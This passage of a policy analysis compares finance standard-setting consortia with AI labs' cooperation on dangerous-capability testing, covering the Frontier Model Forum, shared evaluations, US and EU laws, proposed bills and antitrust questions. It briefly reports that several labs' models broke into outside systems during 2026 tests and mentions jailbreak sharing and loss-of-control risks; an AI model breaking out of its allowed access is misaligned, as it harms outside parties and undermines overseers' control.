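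The investors' experts estimated what each trade would have cost in an open market. They took the average spread quoted that day, halved it because a single trade pays half the spread, and assumed that competition would have narrowed it by 20%. If the spread on a trade was worth $10,000, the estimated overcharge was $1,000. The 20% came from what had happened in other markets, so it was a reasonable basis for dividing the settlement fund but does not prove what the conduct cost investors. Before legal fees, the fund came to about $27 for each $1 million of the $69 trillion in trades that the settlement covered.

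A settlement is also not a finding of guilt. The US Justice Department had reportedly closed its investigation in 2013, and Cote had dismissed the monopoly claims under section 2 while letting the conspiracy claims proceed. Because damages are tripled, a bank might well settle even if it expected to win at trial. But nearly $2 billion is a lot to pay over a baseless claim, and the investors' lawyers had seen far more of the banks' internal documents than the public has.

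Under the US settlement, ISDA set up a licensing committee with equal numbers from dealers and investors, and opened its meetings to the public. Under the EU commitments, ISDA disbanded an older licensing committee and gave the decision to its chief executive. An evenly split committee still needs some dealers to vote for a new competitor. The chief executive can act without their votes, but he works for a board on which dealers hold most of the seats. The US committee approved a licence for the exchange ICE Futures U.S. in July 2018, almost ten years after CMDX was due to open.

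### Formats, access and prices

In both the SWIFT and credit default swap disputes, the complaint was that those who controlled a shared system had kept a competitor out or blocked a new kind of market. La Poste wanted to use SWIFT's message format and did not object to it. The credit default swap cases likewise did not challenge ISDA's contract definitions, which the exchanges needed to succeed.

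A company that owns a standard alone can face the same complaint as a consortium. Thomson Reuters, a data company, had its own codes for securities, and customers built their systems around them. The EU General Court's *Morningstar v Commission* (2016) records the Commission's preliminary view that the company abused its dominance by restricting use of the codes, which made it hard for customers to switch to another supplier. Thomson Reuters offered to let customers pay a monthly fee to use the codes with a rival's data.

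The legal risk of refusing applicants grows as a system succeeds. SWIFT could have refused La Poste in 1977 without much consequence, because most banks still used Telex. By 1994 the same refusal cut an institution off from the market. A consortium may therefore need to open its admission rules when its members have the most to gain from closing them. The extent of this duty is uncertain, because SWIFT, ISDA and Markit all settled before a court could rule on it.

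A shared system can also break the law if its members use it to fix prices, as investors accused the LIBOR panel banks of doing. In 2013 a federal judge in New York dismissed the investors' antitrust claims, reasoning that the banks had always set the rate cooperatively and so had no competition to suppress. An appeals court revived the claims in *Gelboim v. Bank of America* (2016). It decided only that the case could go ahead, but it held that LIBOR was part of the price of a swap, and that banks that conspire to move part of a price are fixing prices, even through a joint process that is legal in itself.

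## What AI labs share today and what laws ask of them

The finance consortia that competition authorities examined had paying members, permanent staff and products that whole markets relied on. AI labs have built nothing on that scale for testing their models. They cooperate through one small non-profit and use free software and guidance written by outsiders. Governments have begun to require tests, but so far they let labs or their auditors choose which ones.

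### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, applicants for membership need a track record of safety, a clear intention to contribute, and the resources to develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) or deploy them at scale.

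Each member has one seat on the board. Most of the directors work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. None comes from a government, a third-party evaluator or a company that only buys AI. ISDA also began as a group of suppliers, but it opened its membership after two years.

The Forum's revenue was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million, or about $500,000 per member, in 2025. SWIFT's was more than €1.1 billion in 2024, though a message network costs far more to run than a discussion forum. The Forum's members also lend it their employees' time, as banks did for FpML, but $3 million a year would probably not pay for a shared testing programme.

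The Forum mostly produces guidance. In March 2025 it proposed that labs publish some details of biological tests, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private. That May it published a brief describing an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model may need further tests or stronger safeguards. The brief offers only initial guidance on how to tell whether a model has reached it.

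The Forum's six members do not include every major AI company. Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House safety accord in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but neither belongs to the Forum. No Chinese or European lab, such as DeepSeek or Mistral, is a member either. A dangerous capability could therefore appear first in a model from a company that has no agreement with the other labs.

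### Sharing warnings

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.
- *Threats* are attempts by outsiders to gain access to a model or manipulate it.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

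The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a member may use shared information, all related to safety or security. One is to inform a lab's own evaluations. The Forum designed its information-sharing system to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It also wants to keep this sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting, because members would share less if warning a rival could lead to a regulatory penalty.

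The agreement lets labs share the first step of an evaluation, identifying the threat, but leaves them to do the rest separately. If one lab found that its model could talk a novice through a difficult step in making a toxin, it could warn the other five, and each could test its own models for the same ability. But each lab would write its own questions and choose its own harness, so nobody could compare the results.

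In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, announced that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Those datasets could become a common test, though in February the Forum was still promising more information about them later in the year.

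The update does not show which members shared information or how much they shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six contribute or some mostly receive it. In its May brief, the Forum was still planning to try sharing with non-members, starting with other AI companies.

### The AI Safety Fund and the virology test

Some of the labs have also paid for tests that none of them owns. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research program, began in late 2023 with money from the Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second round in November 2025. The Forum took over the fund after its manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money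 on narrow projects. Unlike SWIFT, which earns money every year by charging for messages, the fund seems to have a fixed sum that will run out.

The best-known test that the fund supported is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio built to find out whether a model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. Dozens of virologists contributed to its 322 questions. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with an original photograph or microscope image, and asks which of several statements about it are true. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones.

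In the virology test results that SecureBio published in April 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they could search the internet and answered only questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. That August, xAI published a score of about 60% for Grok 4. Models have become much stronger since then. Labs can no longer expect the test to help them show that a model is less capable than a virologist, but it can still measure how far ahead a model is.

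xAI used the test without belonging to the Forum. SecureBio makes the questions available to labs' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, but does not publish the full set. A published set could end up in the data that labs use to train models, which would raise scores without any gain in ability. ISDA could let anyone copy its contract because copying made it more useful, whereas copying makes a test worse.

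The fund also paid the company Nemesys Insights to build a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. According to the Forum's annual report, the set is awaiting a review of whether publishing it would help an attacker.

### Software for running the same test

Two people can put the same questions to a model and get different scores because they used different software. Inspect, which UK AISI released in 2024, reduces this problem. It is a free program for running evaluations, and it divides each test into three parts:

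1. The *dataset* contains the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers.
2. The *solver* controls how the model works on them, including the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts.
3. The *scorer* marks the results.

A lab can keep another organisation's dataset and scorer but replace the solver with one that suits its own model. This lets labs share a scoring method while each does its own elicitation, much as ISDA's Schedule let dealers share a contract and keep the terms they cared about.

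METR, a non-profit third-party evaluator, developed a separate format for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Each task is a package containing the instructions, the agent's starting files and programs, its permissions (such as internet access) and the code that scores the result. Another evaluator can run the package without rebuilding the task.

UK AISI has written a converter that lets Inspect run tasks in METR's format, and METR has moved its own work to Inspect. The research group Epoch AI also uses Inspect, and Google DeepMind has published some of its dangerous-capability tasks in a form Inspect can run. The UK government pays to maintain the software. Simcoe thinks governments are well placed to provide this kind of standard.

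### Writing up the results

Labs also differ in how they describe their tests. OpenAI assessed its o3 model with ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures by the research organisation FutureHouse, but changed the questions from multiple choice to open answers. A score of 50% on the open version is not equivalent to 50% on the original, even though both tests are called ProtocolQA. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that such a change can make a test more realistic, but that readers can't follow it unless the lab documents it well.

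STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its creators work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. A report that follows STREAM covers six subjects:

- the threat that the test is about, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
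- the number and type of questions, and how the testers marked the answers
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation methods
- the scores, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people performed, or a reason for leaving out a human comparison
- the lab's conclusions, what evidence would prove them wrong, and any notable disagreement about them

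Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a lab leave those details out of the public report and give them to an independent body such as UK AISI, which would then add a statement to the report.

A lab can use STREAM's three-page template to write its report, and outsiders can use the same criteria to grade published reports without the lab's cooperation. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a lab could describe a weak test perfectly and get a high grade.

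### What government institutes agree on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded agreement that evaluators should set a clear objective, describe each test separately and give enough detail for others to repeat it. Participants did not agree on how flexible a report template should be or what evaluators should keep secret.

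In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best practice document for third-party evaluators. Automated evaluations are tests that a computer marks, often with the help of another AI model. The document advises evaluators who compare models to always mark answers with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose. If they want to know the most that each model can do, a shared prompt will underestimate any model it works badly on.

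The document is narrower than its subject might suggest. It assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, so it doesn't explain how to build new ones, and it does not cover how to interpret the results. It also leaves out:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents on long tasks, though much of the advice applies to them
- uplift studies

These omitted methods supply much of the stronger evidence about dangerous capabilities. The network's members have written common guidance only for automated tests, which provide the quickest but least complete evidence. The network explains that new third-party evaluators will probably start with these tests, which is a sensible reason to cover them first.

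### Testing agreements with governments

Government institutes also test models themselves. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement to give the US institute now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute worked with UK AISI to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, its work with the two institutes on frontier capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements to its systems.

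On the day of the White House accord, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October the American institute had apparently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

These agreements come closer to a common test than anything the labs have arranged among themselves, because the same testers can give the same tasks to rival companies' models. UK AISI combines results from many models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* without ranking the labs. But each lab negotiates its own agreement and chooses what access to give. A lab that disliked its results could make the next test harder to arrange, which a bank can't do to a central bank that oversees SWIFT under Belgian law.

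### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced the Appia Foundation. Three of Appia's thirteen founding members, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten include the chip designer Arm, the payments company Mastercard and the engineering firms Siemens and Schneider Electric. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta, which are also Forum members, were not among Appia's founders.

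Appia plans to write open specifications that turn broad international standards into criteria an assessor can check. It will divide them into modules so that each company in a supply chain has to assess only its own part. Suppose the furniture maker applies for a loan, and its bank assesses applications with an AI system that a software firm built on a lab's model. The lab would show once that its model meets the relevant modules, and the software firm and the bank could both rely on that evidence. The bank would then check only how it uses the system.

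ISDA's members share its netting opinions in a similar way. The saving could be large for a model that thousands of companies use. Armilla AI, an insurance firm, says shared evidence would also help insurers price AI risks.

Appia's specifications are for *conformity assessment*, which checks whether a product meets stated requirements. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much harm a model could do, often with its safeguards removed. The model in the bank's loan system could meet every requirement for fair and reliable lending and still be able to help someone grow a dangerous virus. Appia could broaden its work, and OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said Appia could turn emerging practices for frontier models into open specifications. That would bring Appia closer to the separate standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

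### What the laws require

No law in Europe or the United States requires labs to run a common capability test. The main measures differ in what they require and who chooses the tests.

| | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models | The lab, within quality rules |
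| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The lab |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | The lab |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the US House | Hire a licensed outside verifier | The verifier, subject to government approval |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a common test. It requires companies to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No official protocol for dangerous capabilities exists yet, so companies mostly look to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show compliance with the Act.

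The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires that evaluations measure what the lab says they measure, that their results apply outside the test, and that others can repeat them. Two labs could satisfy these rules with entirely different tests. Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed the code in 2025. Meta, the sixth, refused, and xAI, which is not a member, signed only the safety chapter.

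California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how much third parties were involved. New York's law is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Both laws require developers to follow the methods they publish.

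In September 2026, California created a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators (SB 813) and another for registering AI auditors (AB 1405), according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Certification shows that an evaluator is qualified, but two certified evaluators may still choose different tests.

### How the FRONTIER Act would use outside verifiers

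The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an independent audit each year of whether it followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

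To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan that sets out the benchmarks and methods it would use and how it would keep them up to date. At least every six months, it would send a report on each lab to the lab and the department at the same time. The lab would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the lab to suspend the model.

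Verifiers would compete for labs' business, as issuers of the Legal Entity Identifier compete for companies. But GLEIF requires every issuer to produce the same kind of record. Under the FRONTIER Act, one verifier could test a lab's model with written questions while another ran uplift studies on a rival's, and nobody could tell from the results which model was more dangerous. A lab could also look for the verifier with the easiest methods. The bill limits this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and by revoking their licence if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the lab ignored their warnings about the problem.

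The FRONTIER Act would also give verifiers wide immunity from lawsuits. People could sue over a death or serious injury only if the verifier was guilty of wilful misconduct. In *Hydrolevel*, the Supreme Court thought that the risk of paying damages gave a standards body a good reason to supervise its committees. The bill would remove most of that incentive and rely instead on the threat of losing a licence.

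The bill would require verifiers to judge whether a lab has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, so two verifiers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions.

A common test could still develop under the bill without another vote in Congress. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments and could order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. It could also set the format of labs' reports, whose summaries must be machine-readable, as FpML records are. If the Secretary had published methods for judging a risk, the department would have to apply them before the Secretary could make the finding needed to suspend a model. Every verifier could easily end up using those methods.

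The bill may not become law in this form. In August a Democratic member was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form their AI legislation would take.

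Anthropic circulated its own draft in October, which would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess frontier models. The department would have to ask a court to block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block one directly. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds.

### Voluntary commitments to the US government

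Federal policy currently relies on voluntary commitments. Under the White House accord, the companies promised four layers of control over their frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the work. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Auditors of different labs can check whether each lab's controls work without using the same capability tests.

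In October, CAISI and two other federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while labs train or test AI agents. The agencies advise developers to limit an agent's access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of its reach. The advice addresses a real problem, since several labs' models had broken into outside systems during tests that year, but it covers how to run a test safely rather than what to measure.

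The government also has a route to testing models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before launch. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the arrangement that had developed as licensing in practice. Government testers with access to every lab's new models could run the same tests on all of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework as of early November, according to The Information.

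## What competition law allows AI labs to do together

No law currently requires labs to run the same capability tests, so a common test would have to come from an agreement between them. Competition law covers any agreement between rivals, but its strictness depends on what they agree to do. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists six kinds of joint safety work, from pooling computing power to pausing development. Four kinds of agreement matter most for evaluations. No court has ruled on any of them for AI labs, so the ranking below is an inference from cases in other industries.

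| What the labs do together | Likely treatment in US law | What could make it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a common test | Rule of reason, low risk | The founders design or interpret the test to hurt a competitor |
| Share test results | Rule of reason, low to moderate risk | The results reveal rivals' unreleased products or launch plans |
| Agree on a threshold | Rule of reason if it is only a definition, otherwise uncertain | The labs promise one another what they will do when a model crosses it |
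| Agree to delay a release | Possibly illegal *per se* | The agreement itself |

### From a shared test to a shared delay

A published test doesn't limit output, because the labs that use it still decide what to release, when, and at what price. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Allied Tube* that safety standards can benefit competition, and both the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 and the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 cover testing.

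The main danger is a test biased toward the labs that wrote it. Suppose five labs write a cyberattack test and choose a harness that gets poor results from their own models. Those models would look safer than a newcomer's. If customers or governments relied on the test, the newcomer would have a complaint much like Hydrolevel's against the engineers who condemned its boiler device.

Sharing results is riskier because a score can be commercially sensitive. Rivals learn little from a released model's score that they couldn't find out by testing the model themselves, but from an unreleased model's score they can learn how strong a competitor's next product will be and roughly when to expect it. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models that were already public. Felstead suggests that they may have feared attention from regulators, though each lab also had an obvious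 commercial reason to hide its next model from the other. Labs could lower the risk by sending their scores to an outside body, which would tell the others only what they need for safety, for example that a model can now guide a novice through a particular step in making a toxin.

Labs could agree only on how to define a threshold, such as that a model is at "level 3" if it raises novices' success by 15 percentage points, and leave each lab to decide what to do about it. ISDA's members did much the same when they agreed on how cross-default works but let each pair of firms choose whether to use it. Labs could also promise one another not to release a level 3 model without certain safeguards. This promise resembles a building code's minimum strength for a beam, and a court would probably weigh its effects, but it also influences what reaches the market and when. If the labs promise not to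 release a level 3 model at all, they have agreed to delay a product.

An agreed delay is the hardest to defend. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points to *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output. He applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a dangerous-capability test triggers a pause by every lab working on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the labs organise it:

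- If each lab decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement to pause, a court could find it illegal *per se*.
- If each lab separately hires the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

Labs won't trust a pause unless everyone commits to it, someone checks compliance and there is a penalty for cheating. Felstead observes that those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

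The labs would want to argue that the pause prevents a catastrophe, but in *Professional Engineers* the Supreme Court refused to hear a defence that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a test result, because the people at risk are mostly not the labs' customers. The labs could also cite *Board of Regents*, where the Court declined to condemn a restriction on televised college football outright because teams need some common rules to have a game to sell. But the Court still found the restriction illegal, and its reasoning fits AI labs badly because they can make their products without one another.

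A pause would also have to satisfy European law. Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit production or technical development, and an American exemption would have no effect on it.

### Why company lawyers hold staff back

A researcher who wants to discuss a dangerous capability with a rival lab often has to ask the company's lawyers first. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in an online journal of national security law, explains why lawyers so often refuse. The legal analysis depends on the details of each case and takes time, so busy researchers may not bother to ask. Lawyers also have more reason to refuse than to approve. A conversation that leads to a lawsuit may leave the company in court for years and paying triple damages, while the harm to safety from a refusal is hard to see and falls mostly on other people.

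Lawyers also have less official guidance than they used to. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines that explained how they would analyse collaborations among competitors and set out "safety zones" for projects they were unlikely to challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the document relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

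The loss may matter less to the leading labs than their supporters suggest. The main safety zone covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and the leading labs almost certainly exceed that. The labs did lose the general explanation of how the agencies think. The two agencies have since held a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to address AI safety.

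A company can also ask for an opinion on a specific plan, through a business review by the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. Both often take months, which is too slow for a warning about a flaw that attackers could exploit next week.

In testimony quoted by Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, described how competition law affects the Forum's members. His example was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese labs have done this to American models on a large scale. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. Evidence of distillation, such as suspicious accounts and patterns of questions, is spread across many companies, but the Forum's members had been cautious about discussing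 how to detect it and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Meserole's members would benefit from an exemption, but his account is specific and fits what lab employees say in private. It is weaker evidence about shared tests, because a court might call it a boycott if labs cut off the same customers together, and a common test doesn't require them to cut off anyone. The Forum's members have already exchanged jailbreaks and safety protocols under their 2025 agreement. Just Security also accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, so removing the legal risk would not remove every obstacle.

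### The Schiff-Banks bill, clause by clause

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to reduce this uncertainty, and two members of the House, one from each party, joined them. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt certain joint work from antitrust law if it addresses one of six risks:

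- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes a loss of control over it, with serious consequences for security or public health.
- AI becomes substantially harder for the people responsible for it to oversee, control or shut down.
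- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes or benefits one of the four countries.

Dangerous-capability evaluations commonly cover weapons, loss of control and self-improvement, so the exemption would apply to most of what a shared test would measure.

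The bill would let companies give each other information or assistance about a covered risk, as long as they act in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. Its listed purposes include "evaluating" and "testing", and assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. One lab could therefore give a rival its test questions, lend it computing power or send engineers to help with elicitation. The clause does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data.

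"Exclusive" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the activity serves another purpose, which could be a problem for some tests. A test of whether a model can break into a computer system also shows how well it writes software, which is one of the main things labs sell. A lab that received a rival's results would be allowed to use them only for security. It would also need reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses, such as keeping the results from its product and pricing teams.

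*Agreed delays.* A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI if their only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

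The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, and the department could use it only in deciding whether to go to court. A competitor or customer harmed by the delay might not know that a notice existed. The explicit exclusion of price fixing and boycotts also applies only to the clause on exchanges. Companies that fixed prices as part of a delay should still lose the exemption, because security would not be their exclusive purpose, but a court would have to decide that.

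Schiff and Banks filed an earlier version of this clause on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). That version protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The version they introduced ten days later also protects the agreement to delay.

*Burden of proof.* A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A judge often cannot decide this until the two sides have exchanged evidence, which ran to more than fifty million pages in the credit default swap case. The exemption would protect an honest lab from paying damages, but perhaps not from the cost and publicity of the lawsuit.

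The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies fail to prove their defence. A court could also stop conduct that meets every condition if the government shows the conduct is likely to increase the covered risks overall. Suppose three American labs agree to hold back their models for six months, and the government believes a Chinese lab will overtake them in that time. A judge could end the agreement even if the labs had acted in good faith.

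### The 2015 cybersecurity law and the bill's prospects

The bill's main model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies would not share information about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that antitrust should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing. Doubts remained, and 20 months later Congress created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange threat information or help one another deal with threats for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the law may have changed little about what was legal but made it far clearer.

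The bill goes further than the 2015 law it is modeled on, which does not protect agreements to delay a product. The 2015 law also rules out exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans, but the bill's exclusions don't mention them. Leaving them out makes sense for a law meant to help labs identify abusive accounts and discuss unreleased models, but it removes a safeguard that competitors and customers might want.

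Lawyers disagree on how much the 2015 law already helps AI labs. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it covers part of their safety research, while Just Security regards it as limited to traditional cybersecurity. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap extends the law's protections only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035.

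The Schiff-Banks bill has not become law and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

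### The September 2026 dispute

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for labs to coordinate a slower pace of development. He wrote that the US government should mediate or at least enable the discussions, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

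OpenAI's Sam Altman disagreed about the waiver. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

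Altman and Amodei may both have been right, because they were talking about different activities. Labs can draft safety standards together under existing law, but agreeing on how fast to develop their products would put them at legal risk.

On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are seeking triple damages and an injunction. They argue that a slowdown makes a subscription less valuable because the product improves more slowly than it would under competition, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

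The complaint relies on the executives' public statements and on press reports, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to.

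The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is probably the agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. Several executives who endorse the same essay may share an opinion without having promised one another anything. Evidence of joint work over several weeks helps the plaintiffs more, but only if the work concerned the pace of development and not, for example, test methods.

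No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. Even a doubtful claim can worry a company's lawyers, because the potential damages are large. Suppose 20 million people each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, for a total of $240 million a year. Tripling that brings the damages to $720 million, and any one defendant could have to pay all of it.

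Government officials were also critical. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, speaking at Georgetown University on 15 September, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors.

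The administration accepts some cooperation between labs, since it promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. It could therefore support the part of the Schiff-Banks bill that protects information exchanges while still opposing agreed delays.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

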